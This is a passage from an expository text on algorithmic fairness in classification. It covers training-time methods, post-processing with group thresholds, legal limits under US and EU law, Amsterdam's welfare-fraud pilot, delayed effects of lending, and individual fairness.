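*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) replaces the error rates with a quantity that is easier to optimise. Its method suits classifiers such as logistic regression, which draw a boundary between the people they approve and the people they refuse. As the boundary moves, an error rate stays the same until the boundary passes someone, and then it jumps, so it cannot guide an algorithm that improves a model in small steps.

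For false positives, Zafar and colleagues measure how far each wrongly approved defaulter lies beyond the boundary. Training then has to keep the covariance between this distance and group membership close to zero:

| (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × gᵢ | ≤ c

Here zᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on the person's group, z̄ is its average, and gᵢ is minus the distance for a wrongly approved defaulter and 0 for everyone else. A smaller c makes the constraint stricter. A second constraint of the same form covers wrongly refused repayers.

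The covariance only approximates the gap in false positive rates. One defaulter far beyond the boundary counts as much as several just past it. The formula also averages over everyone in a group, not only its defaulters. If wrongly approved defaulters lie equally far past the boundary in both groups, the covariance is zero when they make up the same share of each group. For example, they could be 80 of group A's 1,000 applicants and 40 of group B's 500, which is 8% of each group, but the false positive rates would be 20% and 13%.

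In two of three simulated datasets, not using group membership at decision time lowered accuracy by about five percentage points compared with methods that used it. In the third, narrowing only the gap in false negative rates, from 14 percentage points to 4, widened the gap in false positive rates from 25 points to 55.

Zafar and colleagues also compared their method with post-processing on the COMPAS data, this time letting both use race:

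| | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 66.8% | 18 points | 30 points |
| Covariance constraints | 66.1% | 3 points | 11 points |
| Post-processing | 64.5% | 1 point | 1 point |

The covariance method was more accurate but left a much larger gap, so the table doesn't show which method is better. Zafar and colleagues blame the remaining gap on the small training set of 2,639 people. Their optimisation procedure also isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

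### Reweighting the training records

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) reduces fair classification to a series of ordinary weighted classification problems. Almost any existing learning algorithm can be used to solve them, as long as it can give some training records more weight than others.

The method looks for a mixture of classifiers, Q, from which the lender draws one at random for each decision. It works with the Lagrangian, a formula that turns each fairness limit into a charge:

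L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ × (gapₖ(Q) − allowanceₖ)

Each gap compares one group's approval rate with the overall rate among people with the same true outcome. Two groups, two outcomes and two directions make eight gaps, and λₖ is the penalty on gap k. Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game. One player chooses classifiers to make L small, and the other chooses penalties, up to a fixed total, to make it large. The game runs as follows:

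1. Start with equal penalties on all the gaps.
2. Convert the penalties into weights on the training records, and train a classifier on them.
3. Measure that classifier's gaps, and shift the penalties towards those that exceed their allowance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, giving every classifier so far an equal share in the mixture. Stop when neither player could change L by more than a small amount by switching to a different choice.

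Suppose the current penalty is 0.08 on approving group B's repayers less often than repayers overall. Of the 1,500 applicants, 800 are repayers, and 200 of those are in group B. The loss for approving one of group B's repayers falls by 0.08 ÷ (200/1,500) − 0.08 ÷ (800/1,500) = 0.45, and the loss for approving one of group A's rises by 0.15. Wrongly refusing a repayer therefore counts as 1.45 mistakes in group B and 0.85 in group A, so training the next classifier will put more weight on recognising repayers in group B. If the penalty rose above about 0.53, the loss for approving a repayer in group A would be larger than the loss for refusing one, and refusal would become the correct answer for them in training.

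Group membership affects only the weights, so the finished classifiers don't need it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture is nearly as accurate as the best one that meets the limits. The proof assumes that the learning algorithm finds the best classifier for each set of weights, which real algorithms only approximate. The proof allows for sampling error in the gaps, which is largest for the smallest combination of group and outcome.

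The allowance limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so two groups on opposite sides of the overall rate can differ by up to twice the allowance. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, warns of this in the AIF360 version. A lender that wants a gap of at most 10 points should set an allowance of 5.

Drawing a classifier at random raises the same objections as the lotteries in post-processing. To avoid them, a lender can try a grid of weights and keep the single classifier with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. For equalised odds, this means searching over only two numbers when there are two groups, but six when there are four, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

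On four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations, the reduction generally matched or beat the alternatives. Post-processing closed the gaps in error rates but was sometimes less accurate than the reduction at a similarly small gap.

### Training against an adversary

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train two models together. The first predicts the outcome. The second, the adversary, estimates the person's group from that prediction and the true outcome. Training rewards the first model for accurate predictions and for making the adversary's estimates worse.

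The adversary needs the true outcome because group and outcome are usually correlated. In the lending example, 600 of the 800 repayers belong to group A, so the probability that a repayer belongs to group A is 75%. Given the lender's decision as well, the probability is 80% for an approved repayer and 60% for a refused one. Under equalised odds it would be 75% for both. The adversary has to be judged on the probabilities it assigns, because group A is the more likely group in every case, and guessing A is right for 75% of repayers with or without the decision.

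At each step, the first model's weights move against the direction

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

where L_P is the first model's loss, L_A is the adversary's loss, and ∇ marks the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The first term improves the predictions. The second removes the part of that change that lies along ∇L_A, since it could help the adversary. The third makes the adversary's task harder, by an amount that depends on α. To aim for equal opportunity instead, the lender trains the adversary only on repayers.

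If the best possible adversary gains nothing from seeing the prediction, equalised odds holds exactly. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves a related result for an adversary that sees an encoding of the features instead of the prediction. The best such adversary's score is at least the equalised odds gap of any classifier later built on that encoding. Both results require an optimal adversary, because a badly trained one can fail to detect a large gap.

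Zhang and colleagues tried the method on census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining gaps were not statistically significant. The true positive rates converged almost entirely because the model correctly classified 222 fewer high-earning men; it did so for only two more high-earning women.

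Applying the linear program from the previous section to the original model's yes-or-no decisions would have closed both gaps with an accuracy of 83.6%. Adjusting the model's scores instead could have given higher accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues compared their method only with another adversarial method.

The method is also hard to run. Early attempts often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by increasing α and reducing the step size as training went on, but they warn that training quickly breaks down with the wrong settings.

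### Comparing the methods on equal terms

By 2023, hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023) argued in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that two errors had distorted many of the comparisons.

The first mistake is to compare methods that leave gaps of different sizes. Post-processing software usually closes the gap completely, while training methods tend to leave some of it. In the lending example, closing both gaps by adjusting yes-or-no decisions raises the number of errors from 310 to 409. If gaps of 10 points are allowed, the linear program gets the errors down to 358. A rival method that makes 370 errors with gaps of 10 points is therefore less accurate than post-processing with the same gaps, although it looks more accurate when compared with the 409. The COMPAS comparison by Zafar and colleagues has this weakness.

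The other error is to compare methods that start from different models. If one researcher adds a fairness constraint to a powerful model and another post-processes a weak one, the first may get better results only because the underlying model is better.

Cruz and Hardt correct for this with "unprocessing". They take the scores from a model trained to be fair and choose the threshold for each group that makes the decisions as accurate as possible, with no fairness requirement. This shows how good the scores are, so they can compare the model with ordinary ones. They can then post-process the same scores to leave a gap of any chosen size.

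Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations, each pairing a standard learning algorithm with a fairness method or with none. The fairness methods included both versions of Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, a modified form of gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), and two methods that alter the data before training. They trained 50 versions of each combination, with randomly chosen settings, in each of 11 scenarios, for a total of 11,000 models. Ten scenarios used five datasets from a US census survey, each once with four racial groups and once with two. The eleventh used a survey of medical spending.

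In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the one that was most accurate on held-out data, ignoring fairness. They post-processed that single model to leave gaps of various sizes, and tested the results on fresh data. The post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap in all 11 scenarios, within the margin of sampling error.

Training for fairness sometimes helped. With four racial groups, the most accurate model on three of the five census datasets was one that Cruz and Hardt had trained with a fairness method and then unprocessed. Those methods produced better scores, perhaps because some of them used much more computing power. The reduction took 10 to 100 times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, while solving the linear program took a few seconds.

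Cruz and Hardt think the counterexamples from 2017 didn't appear because gradient boosting produces nearly optimal scores on tabular data. All six datasets were tabular, with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them. The result may not carry over to images or text, where scores could be further from optimal.

Some of the scenarios were also weak tests. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap of less than one percentage point on two of the datasets, which left almost nothing to fix. The medical survey had only 23,380 training records, and its results were uncertain. The study did not include the covariance constraint or adversarial training, so the evidence against those methods is indirect. Hardt co-invented post-processing and so had a stake in the outcome, although the code and the results for every model are public.

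The main limitation for a lender is that the best-performing method requires knowing each applicant's group at decision time. A lender that has this information should train the most accurate model it can and then adjust the thresholds. The study gives no guidance for lenders without it, for whom the training methods remain an option.

### Several criteria, private data and wider gaps

Later work has extended post-processing to criteria that some training methods can't enforce. Agarwal and colleagues' reduction can't enforce equal precision, because precision is measured among the people the classifier approves, and that set changes with the classifier. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* enforces it by fixing a target precision. If precision must be within 5 points of 80% in both groups, repayers must make up between 75% and 85% of approvals in each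 group, which is a linear condition on that group's true and false positive rates. The method solves a linear program for each of many targets and keeps the best solution.

On COMPAS and census income data, this method approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalised odds and equal precision all at once, while changing few of the original decisions. Exact equality on all three is still impossible when base rates differ. Demographic parity and equalised odds can then both hold only if repayers and defaulters are equally likely to get loans. Each group's precision then equals its base rate, so precision differs between groups. The method instead finds the smallest change to the original decisions that stays within chosen tolerances, and it too needs each applicant's group.

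*Where to Intervene?* tested the reduction on privacy-protecting artificial records. The reduction kept accuracy close to that of a model with no fairness constraint, but it narrowed the gaps less than post-processing did. On its own, this could be another case of comparing methods at different gap sizes. But equalised-odds post-processing was also often among the methods with the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, which fits Cruz and Hardt's result.

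Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found that post-processing can also widen the gaps. The study applied Fairlearn's version to models from several fields. The figures below give the larger of the two error-rate gaps before and after the adjustment for equalised odds:

| Data | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
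| Law school students | 0.543 → 0.060 | 0.528 → 0.007 | not tested |
| COMPAS | 0.701 → 0.654 | 1.000 → 0.659 | 0.686 → 0.731 |
| Census income | 0.728 → 0.314 | 0.767 → 0.417 | 0.732 → 0.836 |
| Medical survey | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.056 → 0.039 | 0.053 → 0.071 |
| Consumer loans | 0.038 → 0.047 | 0.053 → 0.049 | not tested |
| Agricultural loans | 0.005 → 0.047 | 0.073 → 0.177 | not tested |

Some of the strangest figures are due to very small groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people lowers gradient boosting's original gap on COMPAS from 1.000 to 0.296.

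Narla also chose the thresholds using the same records used to train the models. This is a particular problem for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can almost memorise its training data. On the medical survey, the random forest correctly classified 99.6% of its training records. Cruz and Hardt had avoided both problems by using held-out data and only the largest racial groups.

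Neither problem has been shown to explain the results for the agricultural loans, where the groups were types of business, such as partnerships and corporations. The adjustment also replaced the original models' standard cut-off with thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among defaulters and the accuracy among repayers. When defaults are rare, maximising balanced accuracy usually means predicting many more of them. If a model flagged almost nobody before, the rates at which it flags each group can differ more once it flags more borrowers. To separate the effect of this new goal from that of the fairness constraint, a lender can first choose thresholds for balanced accuracy without the constraint, then measure how much adding it changes the gap on fresh data.

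## Group-specific thresholds in law and their later effects

Adjusting thresholds by group was the most accurate way to equalise error rates in Cruz and Hardt's tests. It also means that two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because one is a man and the other a woman. For this reason, it is the simplest remedy for unequal error rates but also the most likely to be illegal in the United States.

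### American employment law

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule disadvantages one group without a good enough reason.

In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The U.S. Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, holding that employers had to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" even if they meant no harm. The Court also said that "discriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority" was exactly what Congress had banned. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the Act, explains that a worker in a disparate-impact case must first prove a substantial adverse effect on a protected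 group, usually with statistics. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused a less harmful alternative.

Congress added a more specific ban in 1991, after some employment agencies had been converting scores on a federal aptitude test into rankings within each racial group, a practice known as race norming. Under the U.S. Code (2011), employers may not "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results of" employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The first half of that phrase forbids an employer from lowering the pass mark for women to equalise true positive rates. The second half would probably forbid randomly withdrawing some men's passes, as equalised-odds post-processing might require.

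Training methods that use group membership only in past records are easier to defend because the finished classifier applies one rule to everyone. But an employer that chose the rule for its effect on each race could still face a disparate-treatment claim.

### Tests of selection rates

Statistical tests in employment law mostly compare selection rates, so they are closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. Under the "four-fifths rule", part of the federal guidelines on employee selection in the Code of Federal Regulations, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group rate. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but it doesn't set a result that a tool must achieve to pass. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group rate. If the tool produces scores,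 the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

Neither calculation uses the true outcome, which for hiring would be whether a candidate went on to do the job well. Applying the four-fifths rule to the lending example shows how much this matters:

| Lender's decisions | Approval rate, group A | Approval rate, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 56% | 30% | 54% |
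| Equalised odds, with rates of 80% and 20% | 56% | 44% | 79% |
| Perfect prediction | 60% | 40% | 67% |

All three fail. A lender that satisfied equalised odds would come close to passing, and one that never made a mistake would do worse.

### Lending rules since 2025

For decades Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised an "effects test" that let people challenge a lender's practices for disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order could not repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact, but the lending rule was easier to change because the effects test was in a regulation.

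The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the bureau reasoned that discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic does not refer to an action's effects. Intentional discrimination is still illegal. The lender in the example can therefore use a single threshold that approves 80% of group A's repayers and 60% of group B's, since the gap does not by itself breach Regulation B. Lowering the threshold for group B to close the gap would mean treating applicants differently by group.

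The rule also narrowed an exception that might have allowed group-specific thresholds in special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer credit to groups that have had trouble getting it. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) reports. A lender could still set thresholds by neighbourhood income, as Meursault and colleagues did, because the Act doesn't list income level as a protected characteristic. But if it chose neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race, it would risk a claim of intentional discrimination.

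Two lawsuits challenging the rule could change the law again, one filed in Washington in May 2026 and the other in Massachusetts in October. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the Washington plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime and that written arguments will continue until January 2027. It expects the question to reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the bureau. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims.

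### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, a lender needs legal permission to hold data on ethnicity before it can compare error rates by ethnic group. EU law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for bias testing, but only for developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for credit scoring.

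The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this in July 2026 with a broader exception, Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, may do so if the bias is likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

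- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- There are technical limits on reusing the data, and strong security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
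- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions are easier to meet for an internal test than for group-specific thresholds. A lender can delete its ethnicity data after measuring a gap or retraining a model, but it needs the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as it uses separate thresholds. The ban on sharing also makes independent audits harder, since an outside auditor may have to ask the organisation to run the tests and report the totals.

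Article 4a permits testing but does not specify a measure of fairness. It expressly imposes no duty to look for bias on organisations other than developers of high-risk systems. Those developers have such a duty, but for systems used in fields such as employment and essential services it now starts in December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

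### Whether error-rate criteria preserve inequality

An organisation that has the data might still choose the wrong test. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that error-rate criteria fit poorly with EU non-discrimination law. They read the law as aiming at "substantive equality", which means changing the conditions that hold some groups back as well as preventing new discrimination.

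They call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a classifier that perfectly reproduces the recorded outcomes always satisfies it. Equalised odds, equal opportunity and calibration qualify, but demographic parity does not. Of 20 metrics in a 2018 review, they count 13 as bias preserving, although two of those qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected attribute.

Suppose a company trains a classifier on its past hiring decisions. If managers used to turn down qualified women, a classifier that repeats those decisions exactly has no errors, so it satisfies equalised odds. Using a seemingly more objective outcome, such as whether new employees passed probation, may not solve the problem. Some women may have failed because the workplace was hostile, and the company has no results for the women its managers never hired.

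In the EU, a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can be lawful if the organisation shows that it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Some of the tests that European courts use to look for such a disadvantage resemble demographic parity. Equalised odds allows groups to have different selection rates as long as recorded outcomes account for the difference. An employer that relies on it therefore assumes that those outcomes are a legitimate basis for decisions, and would have to justify that assumption in court. Wachter and colleagues recommend metrics that require an explicit decision about which differences are acceptable, for example by comparing selection rates among people with similar salaries.

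The term "bias preserving" overstates the case somewhat, because equalised odds lets a classifier copy past decisions but doesn't require it to. A company that hired everyone, or hired by lottery, would also satisfy it. The argument is stronger when the recorded outcome is an earlier human decision than when it is an event such as repayment, though discrimination elsewhere can affect repayment too. Wachter and colleagues accept that demographic parity and similar metrics can also cause problems if people apply them blindly.

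Another reply is that a criterion can identify a problem without prescribing the remedy, which fits how Hardt, Price and Srebro presented their tests. A lender that finds a 20-point gap can collect rent records, correct its outcome data or choose a different outcome to predict, none of which requires separate thresholds. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) similarly examines the assumptions behind fairness metrics separately from those behind technical interventions.

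This reply works well against the objection that equalising error rates means treating people differently by group, since measuring a gap in error rates doesn't change any decisions. It is less effective against Wachter and colleagues' argument, because a test that relies on biased outcomes can miss the problem. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness might have passed such a test.

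### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city government tried to equalise wrongful flags in Smart Check, a system that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, so a wrongful flag did harm. The model's 15 features did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background. The city trained the model on past investigations, in which caseworkers had judged whether an application was worth investigating. The city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective.

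The original model treated Dutch citizens and other applicants differently:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who didn't need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, which is a different goal from equalising false positive rates. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others were worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, the false positive rate would still have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for the others.

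In a trial on applications from 2021 and 2022, which had no consequences for the applicants, non-Western nationals were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. The city then reweighted the training records. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among the rest. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But it had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened.

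The gap in the last row of the table also grew. Lighthouse calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, but the theorems only rule out fully satisfying the criteria at the same time. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once.

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on live applications. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, the opposite of the original pattern. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city shelved it that November.

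Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias reversed. The bias may have reversed because the applicants had changed since the trial, or by chance, as the pilot lasted only three months. Either way, a test on old records did not predict the gaps that appeared in use.

### How loans change later scores

A lender that does manage to equalise true positive rates may still harm the people it meant to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model in which loans change people's credit scores. Repaying raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, while refusal has no effect on average. The average change in a group's scores is

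Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the lender approves them, and Δ(x) is the average change in score for those it approves. In their simulations, repayment added 75 points and default took away 150, so a borrower could expect to gain only if their chance of repaying was above two-thirds.

The outcome curve plots this average change against the share of the group that the lender approves. It starts at zero, when the lender refuses everyone, and rises as the lender approves the best applicants first. It peaks when the next applicant has a two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls as more of the new loans end in default. Beyond a certain approval rate, the group's average score is lower than if nobody had received a loan.

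Applying the same gains and losses to the lender's 500 applicants from group B gives:

| Decisions for group B | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 120 | 30 | +9 |
| Equal opportunity, with better data | 160 | 30 | +15 |
| Equal opportunity, approving applicants just below the cutoff | 160 | 90 | −3 |
| Equal opportunity, approving refused applicants at random | 160 | 165 | −25.5 |
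| Equal opportunity, cutting group A's approvals instead | 120 | 30 | +9 |

The middle three policies all approve 80% of group B's repayers, the same share as in group A. Their effects differ because each approves a different number of extra defaulters along with the 40 extra repayers. With fewer than 20 extra defaulters, the group's scores rise more than under the current decisions. With between 20 and 50, they still rise, but by less. At exactly 50 they don't change, and above that they fall.

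Seeking profit gives some protection against this. If the loss from a default, relative to the gain from repayment, is larger for the lender than for the borrower's score, then every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score. The lender in the example breaks even at a 70% chance of repayment and borrowers at 67%, so a lender that seeks only profit never lowers a group's average score. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 300 points, borrowers would break even at 80%, and such a lender could lower a group's average.

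Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity can leave the disadvantaged group better off, unchanged or worse off, depending partly on the sizes of the groups. A small disadvantaged group is more likely than a large one to get extra loans under equal opportunity. It is also more likely to get too many, because matching the larger group's true positive rate may take the lender past the peak of the smaller group's curve. When the disadvantaged group is somewhat larger, the lender settles on a true positive rate between those it would choose for each group separately, which can leave the disadvantaged group better off than profit-seeking alone would.

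Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose that group has a few excellent borrowers and many who are almost certain to default. A lender seeking profit approves a smaller share of this group than of the other, but approves nearly all of its members who would repay, so the group already has the higher true positive rate. To equalise the rates, the lender may reject some applicants from the group who would repay. Demographic parity never reduces lending to the group with the lower approval rate, but it is often more likely than equal opportunity to cause too much lending, so neither criterion is always better for the disadvantaged group.

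Liu and colleagues then simulated lending to black and white Americans using the 2003 credit scores. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered black people's average score, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as unconstrained lending did. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the rules lowered black people's average score. In that case the lender breaks even only at a 91% chance of repayment, so it turns away many people who could expect to gain from a loan, and a fairness rule can extend loans to some of them.

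The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the model covers a single round of lending. An average can rise while the people who default are left much worse off. The model assigns no harm to refusal, although someone refused a loan for a car may lose a job.

Mistakes in the scores strengthen the case for equal opportunity. If the lender underestimates how likely group B is to repay, it lends less to that group than would maximise its own profit, so extra loans are more likely to go to people who will benefit.

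Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the lender raises the disadvantaged group's average score as much as it can without giving up more than a set amount of profit. In the example, the lender would approve people in group B with at least a 67% chance of repaying, and would lose about $33 on average on the riskiest of these loans. But it would still use a different threshold for one group, so it would face the same legal problem.

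This approach also depends on knowing how loans affect people. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, developed a training method that lets the user set a limit on the chance of producing a classifier with unfair later effects. With enough data, the method can find a classifier that meets the fairness requirement if one exists.

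## Comparison with individual fairness

Equalised odds and equal opportunity restrict averages over groups, so they give no particular applicant a claim to a loan. Someone who would repay but is refused has no grounds for complaint under either rule if such refusals are equally common in both groups. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed five years before the two error-rate rules, compares people in pairs and requires a lender to treat similar applicants similarly. To apply it, someone must first supply a similarity metric, a function that measures how alike any two people are for the task.

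### The definition and its linear program

The metric assigns every pair of people, x and y, a distance d(x, y), which is zero if they are alike in every respect that should affect the decision. A lender's classifier is individually fair if every pair satisfies

|P(x gets a loan) − P(y gets a loan)| ≤ d(x, y).

Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 can have chances of 90% and 80%, but not 90% and 70%. With more than two possible outcomes, the left-hand side becomes half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across outcomes. Dwork and colleagues also offer a version that limits ratios, so that no outcome can be more than e^d times as likely for one person as for the other. This version suits rare outcomes. For example, if one innocent person has a 0.1% chance of being falsely accused and another has a 1% chance, the difference is less than one percentage point, but the ratio version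 allows this gap only if the two people are at least 2.3 apart.

Ordinary cut-offs usually fail this test. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their chances of repaying. A lender that approves everyone above 70% will always approve an applicant at 71% and always reject one at 69%, although they are only 0.02 apart. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) mentions the same problem in law, where a formal version of the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment would rule out a minimum driving age. An individually fair lender usually has to draw lots, with the chance of approval changing gradually from one applicant to the next.

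Many classifiers satisfy the condition, and the lender can find the most profitable one by solving a linear program. Take three applicants, and let the distance between any two be twice the difference in their chances of repaying. The first and second are then 0.5 apart, the second and third 0.3, and the first and third 0.8. With $300 earned on a repaid loan and $700 lost on a default, the solution is:

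| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Average profit from lending | Chance of a loan, no fairness rule | Chance of a loan, individual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | $200 | 100% | 80% |
| Second | 65% | −$50 | 0% | 30% |
| Third | 50% | −$200 | 0% | 0% |

The rule cuts the lender's average profit from $200 to $145. Guaranteeing the first applicant a loan would force the other two applicants' chances up to 50% and 20%, and profit would fall to $135. With 1,500 applicants, the program must constrain more than 1.1 million pairs, but a computer can still solve it. The solution covers only those applicants, so the lender still needs a way to extend it to new ones.

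The harder problem is finding a metric for the distances between people. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the availability of one "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". They imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would set the metric, and that it would be public and open to revision. Lenders already use a rough metric whenever they compare credit scores. Two advertisers who agree about which people have similar credit can still target opposite ends of the scale, so the metric doesn't determine the decision.

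### What equal error rates permit

Equalised-odds post-processing gave approved applicants in group A a 25/32 chance of keeping their loans, while those in group B always kept theirs. If two approved applicants, one from each group, have the same income, debts and payment history and the distance between them is zero, this gap of 7/32, or about 22 percentage points, violates individual fairness. Equal opportunity can produce a larger gap. Its version with the fewest errors approves half the applicants whom the lender had refused in group B and none of those in group A, so two refused applicants who differ only in group would have a 50% and a 0% chance of approval.

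The two approved applicants' chances of repaying differ by about 0.06, since 86% of approved applicants repay in group A and 80% in group B. That difference is too small to support a claim the lender might make, that the two are at least 7/32 apart, and the lottery applies to group A, whose approved applicants are more likely to repay. The lender would need some other reason, such as evidence that group B's records understate how reliable its members are.

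Equal error rates also let a lender take more care over one group than the other. Suppose group B's records are unusually informative, so that a lender who read them all could approve 90% of its repayers and only 10% of its defaulters. The lender reads every application from group A and gets its usual rates of 80% and 20%. In group B it reads three applications in four and tosses a coin for the rest:

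- True positive rate: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%
- False positive rate: 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%

This satisfies equalised odds exactly. But an applicant in group B whose record would guarantee approval if it were considered has a 12.5% chance of refusal, while an applicant in group A with the same record is certain to be approved.

Equal opportunity permits even more, because the lender could approve 80% of group B by lottery without reading their applications. The lender would have a good reason not to, since it would lose $120,000 on those loans, but an employer choosing whom to interview has less at stake. Individual fairness would rule out all of these practices if its metric placed equally qualified applicants close together.

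Violations of individual fairness also take less evidence to show than unequal error rates do. An error rate is an average, so estimating one takes a sample. For individual fairness, two people are enough, provided that an investigator can run both records through the classifier and see their chances of each outcome. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of an individual notion of fairness should be demonstrable with finite evidence of this kind.

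In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that adjusting decisions by group makes little sense in medicine. Software that reads chest X-rays underdiagnoses patients from under-served groups. They argue that adding a few points to the estimated chance of pneumonia for every patient in those groups would defeat the purpose of personalised medicine, so they want software that gives similar X-rays similar readings. However, the underdiagnosis they want to correct is itself a difference in errors between groups.

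### What individual fairness permits

Treating everyone alike satisfies individual fairness under any metric. In one of Fleisher's two examples, an admissions system rejects every applicant. In the other, the makers of a risk tool like COMPAS raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. Similar people are treated similarly in both cases, yet everyone affected could reasonably complain.

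A defender of individual fairness could reply that such treatment is unjust without being unfair. Fleisher doubts that the two can be separated so easily, since fairness usually requires that a decision maker can justify how it treats people. A notion of fairness that allowed these decisions would also be little help to anyone trying to make algorithms more ethical. However, neither case is a reason to prefer error-rate tests, because equalised odds also permits a lender to refuse everyone, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect whether it is satisfied.

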